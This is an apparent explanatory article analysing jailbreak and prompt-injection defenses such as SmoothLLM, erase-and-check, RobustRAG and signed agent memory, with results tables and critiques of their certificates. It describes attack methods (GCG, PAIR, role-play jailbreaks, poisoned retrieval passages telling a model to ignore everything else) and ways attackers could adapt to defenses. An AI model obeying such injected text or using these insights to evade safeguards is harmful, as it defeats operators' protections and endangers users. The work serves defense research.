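In tests by Robey and colleagues, swap noise with more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both Vicuna and Llama 2. They also tested suffixes optimized on Vicuna against five closed models. Without the defense, the suffixes jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 28.7 percent of goals and PaLM-2 on 24.9 percent. SmoothLLM reduced the rate to below 1 percent on all five models. For these headline results, they tried many combinations of N and q and plotted the best one.

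A more informative comparison fixes the settings at N = 10 and q = 5 percent. It uses JBB-Behaviors, a test set that standardizes the harmful requests, the attack prompts and the judge. It also includes PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request into something more persuasive. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
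|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 82 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

According to the vote formula, ten copies block most prompts whose α is well above one half and let through most of those whose α is well below it. If PAIR still succeeds on 47 percent of goals against Vicuna, α is probably below one half for about half of the prompts, and adding copies wouldn't stop those.

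The defense also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50 percent, the same settings with swap noise lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7 to 62.1 percent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 66.1. Using less noise preserves more accuracy but also reduces α.

Robey and colleagues called SmoothLLM the state of the art in their preprint's abstract. In the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, they made the more modest claim of "improved robustness" against the four attacks they had tested.

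### A premise that the attacker controls

A certificate for replaced tokens rests on the clean score of a known prompt x and has this form:

for every x′ within d replacements of x, the smoothed score of x′ is at least τ.

The defender measures the clean score before the attacker does anything, and no choice of x′ can undo it. The formula for SmoothLLM has a different form:

if S is k-unstable, SmoothLLM blocks G followed by S with the probability given above.

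The theorem is correct for any suffix that meets the condition. But k is a property of the suffix, so the defender can only measure it on known suffixes and hope that new ones are similar. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, calls such certificates conditional. When an attack doesn't meet the condition, the certificate guarantees nothing, and any remaining safety comes from the model itself. On the audit's 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, the average attack success rate across six models was 13.33 percent without a defense and 15.17 percent with SmoothLLM.

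In smoothed analysis, α is 1 − μ(P), where P is the attack prompt. A worst-case guarantee would have to limit μ(P) for every prompt the attacker could write, but the k-instability assumption excludes prompts with high μ(P). Without such an assumption, the certificate for the GPT-4o detector under similar character noise covered fewer than four changed characters on average.

Robey and colleagues call their premise a simplifying assumption and introduce the formula as an aid for choosing N and q. It works well for that purpose. For instance, it shows that ten copies at q = 5 percent make too few changes for a suffix with k = 8. But it is misleading to quote the resulting 99 percent as the probability of stopping an attacker.

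### Do attacks really break at k?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the premise in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They took 500 harmful requests, produced attack prompts with GCG and PAIR for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, changed different numbers of characters in the suffixes and recorded how many attacks still worked. If all the suffixes were k-unstable with the same k, the success rate would stay level up to k − 1 changes and then drop to zero. Instead it fell steeply at first, then more slowly, and leveled off above zero. The curve

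ASR(i) = a × e^(−bi) + c

fitted the results well in every combination of model, attack and noise. Here i is the number of changed characters, b sets the speed of the decline, and c is the level at which it stops.

For GCG on Llama 2, swap noise gave a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013, and patch noise gave a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043. (Some of the paper's references to its own graphs mix up the two sets, but the proof for swap noise and the discussion of how the two kinds differ both support this pairing.) The fitted success rates are:

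| Characters changed | Swap noise | Patch noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the curve's shape by assuming that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has a probability p of hitting one, the attack survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which declines exponentially. The value of b for swap noise corresponds to a p of about 31 percent. Patch noise changes neighboring characters, so it can miss all the critical ones at once, and its curve falls more slowly.

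The gradual decline is consistent with k-instability, because a mixture of suffixes, each k-unstable but with its own k, could produce the same average curve. Testing this would require altering the same suffix many times with the same number of changes. If the mixture explanation is right, the suffix should always fail or always work, but if the critical-character explanation is right, the outcome should vary with which characters change. Either way, no single k describes all the suffixes, and a defender most needs to know about those that survive 20 changes.

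The success rates of PAIR prompts generally declined more slowly than those of GCG suffixes and leveled off higher, which makes sense for an attack that works through persuasion.

### Allowing for survivors

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict premise with a looser one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, given that at least k of its characters change, the altered prompt still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero removes the survivors that the strict definition rules out. The lower bound on the per-copy blocking probability becomes

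α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[X ≥ k],

where X again follows the hypergeometric distribution. This version counts nothing at all for copies with fewer than k hits, even though many of those would fail too. It also treats every picked character as changed, which is slightly optimistic, since one replacement in 100 restores the original. The vote formula stays the same.

Their worked example is an organization that runs Llama 2 and wants to block GCG attacks at least 95 percent of the time. It accepts a residual success rate of ε = 0.05 once enough characters have changed. On the fitted curve for swap noise, the success rate drops below 5 percent at 5.49 changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and q = 10 percent means that 24 characters are picked. At least six of those land in the suffix 97.8 percent of the time, so

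α ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend N = 10 copies. The vote formula then gives a blocking probability above 99.99 percent, far more than the organization asked for. Two copies would already give 99.5 percent, because a tie counts as blocked.

The same exercise fails with patch noise. The fitted curve falls to 5 percent only once 28 characters have changed, and it levels off at 4.3 percent. SmoothLLM picks only 24 characters in this example, so the organization would have to accept a larger ε or use more noise.

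The success rate on the curve used to choose ε is a share of all the GCG suffixes, including those that didn't work in the first place. Extended back to zero changes, the curve for swap noise starts at about 30 percent. If roughly that share of suffixes worked originally, the 4.4 percent that succeed after six changes are about 14 percent of the working ones. Using 14 percent for ε lowers α to 0.84, and ten copies would still block 99.8 percent of attacks, so this correction hardly matters.

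Averaging over suffixes matters much more. ε is defined for a single suffix but estimated from hundreds. Suppose that 5 percent of copies survive because one suffix in 20 is immune to the noise, while the other 19 always break. The vote then blocks 95 percent of attacks, whether it uses ten copies or a thousand. The 99.99 percent figure would be correct only if every suffix had the same low chance of surviving.

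An attacker can exploit such differences without any new technique. Under swap noise, 1.3 percent of the suffixes in the experiment, or six or seven out of 500, should survive a large number of changes. If the same few survive each time, the attacker can identify them by running SmoothLLM locally and use only those.

The threat model of Kumarappan and Mehrotra does not cover this possibility. They assume that the attacker can't see the random draws and can't adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies within a single run of SmoothLLM. Keeping the draws secret is a reasonable condition that any defender can meet. But the ε in their example comes from suffixes that GCG optimized without regard to the defense, and an adaptive attacker would use different ones. The organization therefore gets an average-case guarantee for a distribution of attacks like the ones it collected. Kumarappan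 and Mehrotra say that the fitted numbers belong to one pairing of model and attack, and that anyone deploying the defense would have to measure them again.

### Repairing the copies before the vote

A newer defense also takes a vote across randomly altered copies of the prompt, but it repairs each copy before sending it to the model. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may respond unpredictably to garbled text because it saw little of it in training. Their method randomly changes characters or words in each copy, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarizing or translating. If the model agrees to answer most of the repaired copies, the user gets its answer to the original prompt.

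The seven operations come from SemanticSmooth, a defense introduced in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Ji, Hou and colleagues, including some of the people behind SmoothLLM, designed it because earlier defenses did not handle attacks based on meaning without sacrificing too much usefulness.

The guarantee in the title is a theorem about the vote. If f is the acceptable probability of failure, the vote blocks the attack with probability at least 1 − f whenever

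α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/f) / (2N)).

This condition follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. With ten copies and f = 5 percent, the condition holds when α is at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues describe it as a requirement, but it is only sufficient, since the exact binomial formula shows that an α of 0.70 is enough.

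The theorem takes α as given, so it applies equally to SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth or any other method that votes over independent copies. It can't explain why α would be high for a particular attack. To connect α to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

and call L a Lipschitz constant. That term normally refers to a maximum rate of change. Here L is a minimum rate: the model must become more likely to refuse by at least a certain amount for each additional bit of noise. Starting from α(0) = 0, reaching 0.89 at q = 10 percent means that every further 1 percent of noise must raise the probability of a refusal by about nine percentage points. This is the fragile attack again, with a slope in place of k. A jailbreak that keeps its meaning under the noise and through the paraphrase has an L close to zero, and no practical amount of noise would then satisfy the condition.

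Repairing a damaged copy of the prompt could also restore the attack. Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't undo the damage, because the damage is local while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. Their measurements support this for GCG. On Qwen2.5, damage alone reduced the attack's success rate from 19.4 to 10.3 percent, and damage followed by repair reduced it to 1.0 percent.

They compared several defenses on AdvBench requests and measured how many instructions the defended model followed correctly in a separate, harmless test. These are the results for Vicuna, in percent. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines different jailbreak strategies, and the Erase-and-Check defense removes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The figures for SemanticSmooth and Disrupt-and-Rectify are for the versions in which a small trained network picks the operation.

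| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 96 | 80 | 37.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 19.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 19.8 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2 | 22 | 44 | 35.4 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0 | 20 | 38 | 36.7 |

Disrupt-and-Rectify clearly improves on SmoothLLM, which cut the number of correctly followed instructions almost in half, but has a smaller advantage over SemanticSmooth. When PAIR attacked each defended Vicuna model directly, its success rate rose to 60 percent against SmoothLLM and 22 percent against Disrupt-and-Rectify. These results do not show how well either defense resists stronger adaptive attacks.

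### The case for a cheap defense

These methods can be useful even without a proof against every attack. A company can put SmoothLLM in front of a model it rents, without retraining the model or seeing its parameters. Most people who try a jailbreak probably copy one, and a defense that disrupts copied suffixes stops them. Two copies of the prompt may be enough. With Disrupt-and-Rectify at q = 5 percent, using two copies kept GCG's success rate at or below 1 percent, compared with 49.4 percent without a defense, and took 1.6 seconds per prompt instead of 0.7.

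But a simpler tool works as well against GCG suffixes. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is to a language model and rejects gibberish. On JBB-Behaviors, it reduced GCG's average success rate over four models to 0.5 percent, compared with 0.75 percent for SmoothLLM. In the comparison on Vicuna, it barely affected how well the model followed instructions. Voting over altered copies is therefore worth using only if it works better against fluent attacks, which the filter often misses. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's average success rate from 53 percent to about 21 percent, while the filter cut it only to 36 percent. Disrupt-and-Rectify helps more, but it still let through 38 percent of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks on Vicuna.

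Robey and colleagues also argue that defending takes less computation than attacking, which is true for a single prompt. GCG needs about 256,000 queries and one to two hours of computing to produce a suffix, while SmoothLLM needs perhaps ten queries and about four seconds to stop it. But the attacker can reuse or publish the suffix without computing it again, whereas the defender has to run SmoothLLM on every prompt from every user, and nearly all of those prompts are harmless. Ten copies mean nine extra queries per prompt, so the defense has used more queries than the attack after about 28,000 prompts.

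## Attacks outside the certified set of edits

Better proofs could raise d, the number of changed tokens that a certificate covers, but counting changed tokens is a poor way to measure how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing one token can be enough to make a harmful request harmless, yet someone can also reword the request so that every token differs and still be asking for the same thing.

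### A bomb, a cake and a paraphrase

"Explain how to make a bomb" and "Explain how to make a cake" differ in one word. If a safety detector flags the first request and has a certificate that covers any one-word replacement in it, the detector must also flag the second. A detector that classifies both requests correctly therefore can't have such a certificate for the first.

"Describe the steps for building an explosive device" shares no words with the bomb request but means nearly the same thing. A budget large enough to reach this paraphrase must allow every word to change, so it also includes the cake request and every other text of similar length. No value of d covers the harmful rewordings without also covering the harmless neighbors.

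In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues turn this into a formal limit. They define K(x) as the smallest number of tokens whose information must disappear before the request x stops being harmful. Some change of K(x) tokens then makes the request harmless, so the largest radius within which every text is still harmful is at most

K(x) − 1.

For the bomb request, K is 1 and the limit is zero. Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for their 50 AdvBench requests, and the limit averaged 2.12 tokens, slightly above the certified average of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector. On short requests like these, a stronger proof could raise the certified average very little without also covering harmless prompts.

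The limit applies to a detector only if its verdicts match human judgment on all nearby prompts. A detector that raises many false alarms can have a larger radius, and the very low threshold in these experiments makes false alarms easier to trigger. Suppose the defender masks each token with 10 percent probability and a second model fills the gaps, so that "cake" is masked in a tenth of the copies. If the second model replaces "cake" with something dangerous more than about once in 2,200 times, the average score exceeds the threshold of 4.6 × 10^−5 and the detector flags the cake request.

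Longer prompts appear to leave more room for certification. In the test that repeated each request five times, Chen and colleagues put the limit set by meaning at 14.60 tokens, more than twice the best certified average. But this way of lengthening a prompt is artificial, because edits must remove the harm from all five copies. A thousand-token story still has a K of 2 if its harm depends on two words.

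Suffixes can change a prompt's meaning too. For example, Chen and colleagues turn a harmful prompt into a reasonable one by appending an instruction to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous. A certificate for long suffixes would also cover this harmless prompt.

### Synonym lists

One way to bring the budget closer to meaning is to allow only synonyms, so that "bomb" could become "explosive" but not "cake". *SAFER* (2020) certifies text classifiers against swaps from a predefined synonym list, using randomized smoothing and only the model's outputs.

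Meaning can also drift if an attacker can replace a synonym with one of its own synonyms. "Bomb" could become "device", then "machine", then "appliance". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) prevents this by basing each word's allowed substitutes on the original text. Each substitute must also fit its context, which is checked by using a language model to score the word and the six words on either side before and after the swap. The log-probability may drop by at most 5, so the new passage can be at most about 150 times less probable.

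These rules define a precise set of edits that mostly preserve meaning, but they cover only a small share of the ways to say the same thing. They exclude reordering a sentence, translating it or presenting it as a fictional chemist's dialogue. The restriction is reasonable when the attacker needs the text to remain the same film review, but a jailbreaker doesn't need to preserve the original prompt.

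### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, do without noise. Their method, erase-and-check, wraps a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. The simplest version handles suffixes:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts.

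Erase-and-check's guarantee holds because, if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened texts is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

The filter's accuracy on harmful requests without suffixes is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of erase-and-check under attack, and it can be measured without attack prompts. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to classify requests, and this filter detected 92 percent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Their second filter, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DistilBERT, detected all 120 harmful requests held out for testing. With d = 20, erase-and-check maintains at least these detection rates for every suffix of up to 20 tokens, the length of a standard GCG suffix. Without erase-and-check,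 12-token suffixes from a version of GCG reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

This guarantee is worst-case over suffixes but only average-case over requests. An attacker whose request is among the 8 percent of harmful requests that the Llama 2 filter misses doesn't need a suffix.

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one of the shortened texts, whereas SmoothLLM takes a majority vote. The stricter rule is workable because attackers have little reason to make a filter reject a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues also proved that a majority vote over the same texts could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Part or all of a suffix of length ℓ remains in ℓ of the texts, and an attacker might get the filter to pass all of them. If they make up more than half of the texts, the majority vote passes the harmful prompt.

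The certificate from Kumar and colleagues assumes that the harmful request is still in the prompt, word for word, and that the attacker has only added tokens at the end. They leave changes to the request itself for future work. The certificate covers 20 arbitrary added tokens, compared with at most four under the masking bound at β = 0.1, but it doesn't cover a paraphrase. Removing the noise therefore extends the proof to longer attacks, but the main restriction remains that the proof covers only a fixed set of edits.

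### The price of a larger set

Erase-and-check can cover more kinds of addition by deleting more combinations of tokens. To handle one inserted block, it deletes every run of up to d consecutive tokens. To handle tokens scattered through the prompt, it deletes every subset of up to d tokens. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the number of shortened texts is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check after deletion |
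|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 610 |
| Anywhere, scattered | about 600 billion |

With the fast DistilBERT filter, checking a prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

Even with more computing power, erase-and-check would reject some harmless prompts, because added words can change what a request means. "Explain how to make a bomb disposal robot" is "Explain how to make a bomb" with two more words. If the filter flags the shorter request, erase-and-check must also reject the longer one, because its certificate covers every short suffix, including those that make the request harmless. Allowing deletions throughout the prompt makes this worse. A long newspaper article probably contains the words of many harmful requests in the right order, and a method that can delete everything else will find them.

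In tests by Kumar and colleagues at d = 20, the method accepted 97 percent of safe prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98 percent with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which averaged fewer than 15 tokens and covered topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie. They are a poor test of how the method treats people with a legitimate reason to mention bombs.

### Fluent jailbreaks in an audit

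In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested cases outside these premises. They collected 100 semantic jailbreaks, fluent prompts that work through their meaning rather than through a removable string of odd characters. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and many used role-play or invented personas. In one, survivors of a plane crash need to know how to make weapons and drugs.

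The audit covered six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and produced 13,800 records, 7,800 of them from single-prompt tests. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, labeled the responses, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the premise of each defense and the pattern they expected if semantic jailbreaks violated it. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that character noise would leave the attack intact and that success rates would stay level or rise. For erase-and-check, they predicted that deleting more text would make no difference. They also tested two defenses that rewrite the prompt:

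- **Semantic smoothing**, the SemanticSmooth method of Ji and colleagues, takes a vote over reworded copies.
- **Self-denoised smoothing** masks 30 percent of the tokens in each of seven copies, asks the model to fill in the gaps and takes a vote. Its published certificates cover word replacement in text classification, not jailbreaks.

In both cases, the prediction was that the rewritten copies would preserve the attack. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

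| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

The prediction for erase-and-check held exactly. Its success rate was 13.16 percent whether it deleted up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt, even though 50 percent averaged 198 tokens. For each prompt, the shortened versions were either all judged safe or all judged unsafe.

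Some of these jailbreaks contain an intact harmful question surrounded by a long story. In principle, erase-and-check could delete the blocks before and after the question. But for a 400-token prompt and blocks of up to 200 tokens, there are billions of combinations to check, and the method would also reject any long text containing a passage that looks harmful on its own. If the attacker has also reworded the question, deleting text cannot recover the original question.

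### How much the audit establishes

Even without a defense, four of the six models refused every prompt. A defense could not improve on that, so any evidence that defenses help comes only from Granite and Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues conclude that choosing a well-aligned model matters more than choosing a defense, at least for single prompts like these. The prompts were already public, so developers may have trained some of the models to refuse them.

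Many of the differences are also small. The increase in the mean from 13.33 to 15.17 percent with SmoothLLM could easily be chance. If all 600 tests are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 6. The rise on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 percent would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, but one or two such results would be expected among 30 comparisons of a defense with its baseline. The audit is therefore better evidence that SmoothLLM doesn't help much against these prompts than that it makes models less safe.

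The mean for erase-and-check combines decreases and increases in attack success. Success fell by 13 points on Granite and 4 on Phi-4, but rose by 11 on DeepSeek-R1, 4 on Gemma and 1 on OLMo. Without the increases, erase-and-check would look modestly useful. Pratap and colleagues attribute such increases to the defenses. That explanation is hard to accept for a filter, which can block a prompt but can't make a model answer one it would have refused. The rise on DeepSeek-R1, from 0 to 11 successes in 100, is also too large to dismiss as chance, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way.

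The clearest counterexample is self-denoised smoothing on Granite, where it cut the attack success rate from 56 to 28 percent. This difference is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons. Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to expose the request. On Phi-4, however, the attack success rate rose from 24 to 36 percent, just short of a statistically significant change.

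None of the attackers adapted to a defense, since the prompts were already in circulation. The defenses' failures are more significant because anyone could copy these prompts. An attacker who knew about the masking could also look for a story that survives it, so the success on Granite is less reassuring.

### When rewriting helps

Ji and colleagues report much better results for semantic smoothing. In the version published in December 2025, they report strong robustness to manually written jailbreaks as well as automatic attacks such as GCG and PAIR. In their comparison, Lin and colleagues also found a large effect against PAIR on Vicuna.

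The two sets of results differ on how rewriting affects a fluent attack. Some jailbreaks work because their wording disguises a request that the model would refuse if it were stated plainly. A summary such as "The user wants a character to explain how to make a bomb" can remove the disguise, because it is easier to recognize than three paragraphs of dialogue. In other jailbreaks, the model recognizes the request but complies because of the fictional setting, which all seven paraphrases preserve if they are faithful. In the audit, votes on a given prompt tended to be nearly all safe or all unsafe, which fits the second explanation. Vicuna is also an older and less robust model, so the results may not carry over in either direction.

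Semantic smoothing has no certificate, but it is possible to state what one would require. For a prompt x, let g(x) be the share of its rewritten copies that the model refuses. Suppose that for any two prompts with the same meaning, the rewriting model produces nearly the same distribution of copies, so that the distributions overlap in all but a share t of their probability. Then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ t.

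If the model refuses 95 percent of the copies of a plain request and t is 0.1, it refuses at least 85 percent of the copies of any paraphrase. This would measure the attacker's budget by meaning instead of edits. It is hard to prove a limit on t for every paraphrase an attacker could write, because the rewriting model is also a language model, and an unusual prompt can mislead it. The proof would also need a definition of "the same meaning" that settles whether a story about making a bomb means the same as a request for instructions.

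### Counting passages instead of edits

Prompt injection is even harder to cover with an edit budget, because the attacker may write a whole passage. But unlike with jailbreaks, the defender can use a clear boundary between text the attacker could have written and text they couldn't.

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant documents and pastes them into the prompt before the model answers. One poisoned web page among ten can contain a false statement or an instruction to ignore everything else. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the attack by the number of poisoned passages. It allows the attacker to write anything in them, at any length, and to know every detail of the defense.

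The RobustRAG defense has the model answer the question using one passage, or one small group of passages, at a time, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer from its own group but not the answers from the other groups.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote over the answers it gets from each retrieved passage. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. The poisoned passage displaces the lowest-ranked clean one, so nine clean passages remain. If five of them yield A, three yield B and one yields C, A leads by two votes. The attacker can add only one vote to B, so A still wins. In general, the attacker can't change the result if the leading answer's margin among the remaining clean passages is larger than the number of poisoned passages.

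Free text is harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are different strings. Xiang and colleagues therefore extract keywords from each answer and count every keyword at most once per answer. The model then sees only the question and the keywords that reach a threshold, without any of the passages. With ten passages that all yield an answer, the default threshold for short answers is two. One poisoned passage then has limited influence:

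- A keyword in two or more honest answers always stays.
- A keyword in one honest answer stays if the attacker repeats it.
- A keyword in no honest answer never gets through.

If no honest passage leads to the answer "Fuji", the attacker can't get "Fuji" onto the list. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination of keywords that the attacker could keep and record the worst answer. If there are too many combinations to check, they count the certificate as a failure. A second method adds up the probabilities that the isolated calls assign to each possible next token. Each probability is at most 1, so one poisoned passage can again shift the total only by a limited amount.

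### Certified answers with one bad passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several datasets. The table below shows the percentage that Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered correctly with ten passages. The certified column allows for one poisoned passage, and the short-answer rows use the keyword method.

| Task | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
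| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81 | 71 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71 | 38 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61 | 26 |

On 71 of the 100 multiple-choice questions, no text that an attacker could put in one passage would make the final answer wrong. This guarantee is much stronger than a certificate for two changed tokens because it covers any text, whether a single strange character or a thousand words of fluent argument. But the 71% figure is an average over a set of questions, and an attacker who can choose the question would pick one of the other 29.

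Isolation did not lower accuracy on short RealtimeQA answers when there was no attack. RobustRAG got 71 percent right, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. Depending on the task and method, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long.

Certified accuracy is well below the accuracy under actual attacks. When Xiang and colleagues inserted a prompt injection into one of the ten passages, ordinary RAG answered 5 percent of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 72 percent. The certificate guarantees 38 percent. A stronger attack might close part of the gap, but the proof also assumes that the attacker can make the most damaging choice every time.

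### When a passage budget is realistic

It is reasonable to assume a limit on the number of poisoned passages when an attacker has to do separate work for each one. In web search, an attacker can publish any number of pages, but getting several into the top ten results means competing with established sites. Xiang and colleagues therefore consider one bad passage in ten a practical setting. The assumption is weaker for obscure topics, where there are few legitimate pages to compete with, and it fails if several of the results come from one website that the attacker controls.

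Honest passages that help answer the question must also outnumber poisoned ones. If only one page contains the answer, a single poisoned page can match it. Certified accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages grew and reached zero at five out of ten. Questions that require combining facts from several documents are also difficult, because no isolated call receives all the facts.

Many prompt injections don't involve a group of passages. If someone asks an assistant to summarize one email, there are no other passages to outvote it. The certificate also covers only the combined answer, so if the isolated calls could send messages or run programs, one poisoned passage could do damage before the system counted any votes.

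### Agents that write their own memory

Some agents store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, sometimes for other users. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that the assumptions behind RobustRAG don't fit this case. RobustRAG takes the number of poisoned passages as given and assumes that the attacker planted them in a fixed collection. With a shared memory, an attacker can keep adding entries through ordinary conversations, so the number of poisoned entries depends on how persistent the attacker is.

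The first part of Sharma's defense adds a cryptographic signature to each entry when the agent writes it and ignores entries without a valid one. This stops attackers who have broken into the database but lack the secret key, and it reduced their success rate from at least 93 percent to zero. It doesn't stop a legitimate user who gets the agent to write a false entry, because the agent signs that entry too.

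The second part limits the influence of signed entries. The system retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, and a judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common label decides which answer the user gets.

With one bad entry among the 20, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 25 percent. If at least three of the five draws must include it for the attack to succeed, the chance of success is at most

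10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4 percent.

Sharma measured 8.0 percent in 450 trials. The bound rises to 40.2 percent with two bad entries and 68.4 percent with three. It also depends on the number of honest entries, and is 41.5 percent with only ten honest entries and one bad one.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the attacker needs three malicious answers out of five, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth gives the third label. The 10.4 percent bound holds if the system never resolves a tie in the attacker's favor. If it always resolved ties that way, the bound would be 36.7 percent.

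In one run of 15 scenarios, voting over labels instead of exact wording reduced the attack success rate from 93.3 percent to 13.3 percent on the same answers. A vote over exact wording favors the attacker because malicious answers tend to repeat the same false claim in similar words, while honest answers vary. A judge that could reliably recognize malicious answers would make the vote unnecessary, so a deployed system would more plausibly group answers that make the same claim, without knowing which claim is true.

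An uncertified defense that compares the answer with and without memory did at least as well in the same setting, with an attack success rate of 3.8 percent. Sharma's method has the advantage of a bound, but the bound holds only if the number of bad entries stays within the assumed limit. The random draws don't enforce that limit, so the operator has to enforce it when the agent writes to memory, for example by rejecting near-duplicates or capping how many entries one account can add. An attacker with many accounts could still get around the cap.

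## Safety bounds estimated from a sample of prompts

The certificates described so far hold for every change within a stated set. Average-case guarantees instead cover prompts drawn from a probability distribution. A tester draws a sample, counts the failures and reports a result such as "with 95 percent confidence, the model fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of prompts from this distribution". The prompts can have any length and wording, and in the simplest version the tester needs only the model's answers. But the result gives only an upper bound on the failure rate and doesn't identify which prompts fail.

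### No failures in 3,000 prompts

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of the prompts in some distribution. A tester draws n prompts independently and finds k failures. The standard upper bound on p, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is exactly β:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = β, summed over i from 0 to k.

For 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05. If the tester finds no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = β, so

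p = 1 − β^(1/n).

With 3,000 prompts and no failures, the bound is about 0.1 percent, which allows up to about 1,000 expected failures in a million more prompts from the same distribution. One failure in the sample raises the bound to 0.16 percent, and ten raise it to 0.56 percent. For a sample of n prompts with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million prompts with no failures.

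The 95 percent means that if many testers repeated the experiment with fresh samples, at most 5 percent of them would report a bound below the true rate. Some papers instead give an interval and split the 5 percent between its two ends, which puts the upper end at 0.12 percent for 3,000 clean prompts.

### What the average is taken over

In such a test, the prompt the tester draws, the way the tester perturbs it, and the answer the model samples for a fixed prompt can all vary at random. What a bound means depends on which of these it covers. A failure rate of 0.1 percent could mean that one prompt in 1,000 always fails, or that every prompt fails once in 1,000 answers. Ordinary users would see equally many failures in both cases, but someone who chooses the prompt could get a failure every time in the first case and only once in 1,000 answers in the second.

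In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and study only the answers. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. Once part of an answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a certain lower bound on the probability of harm, because unexplored branches can only increase the total. The search favors probable branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful answers.

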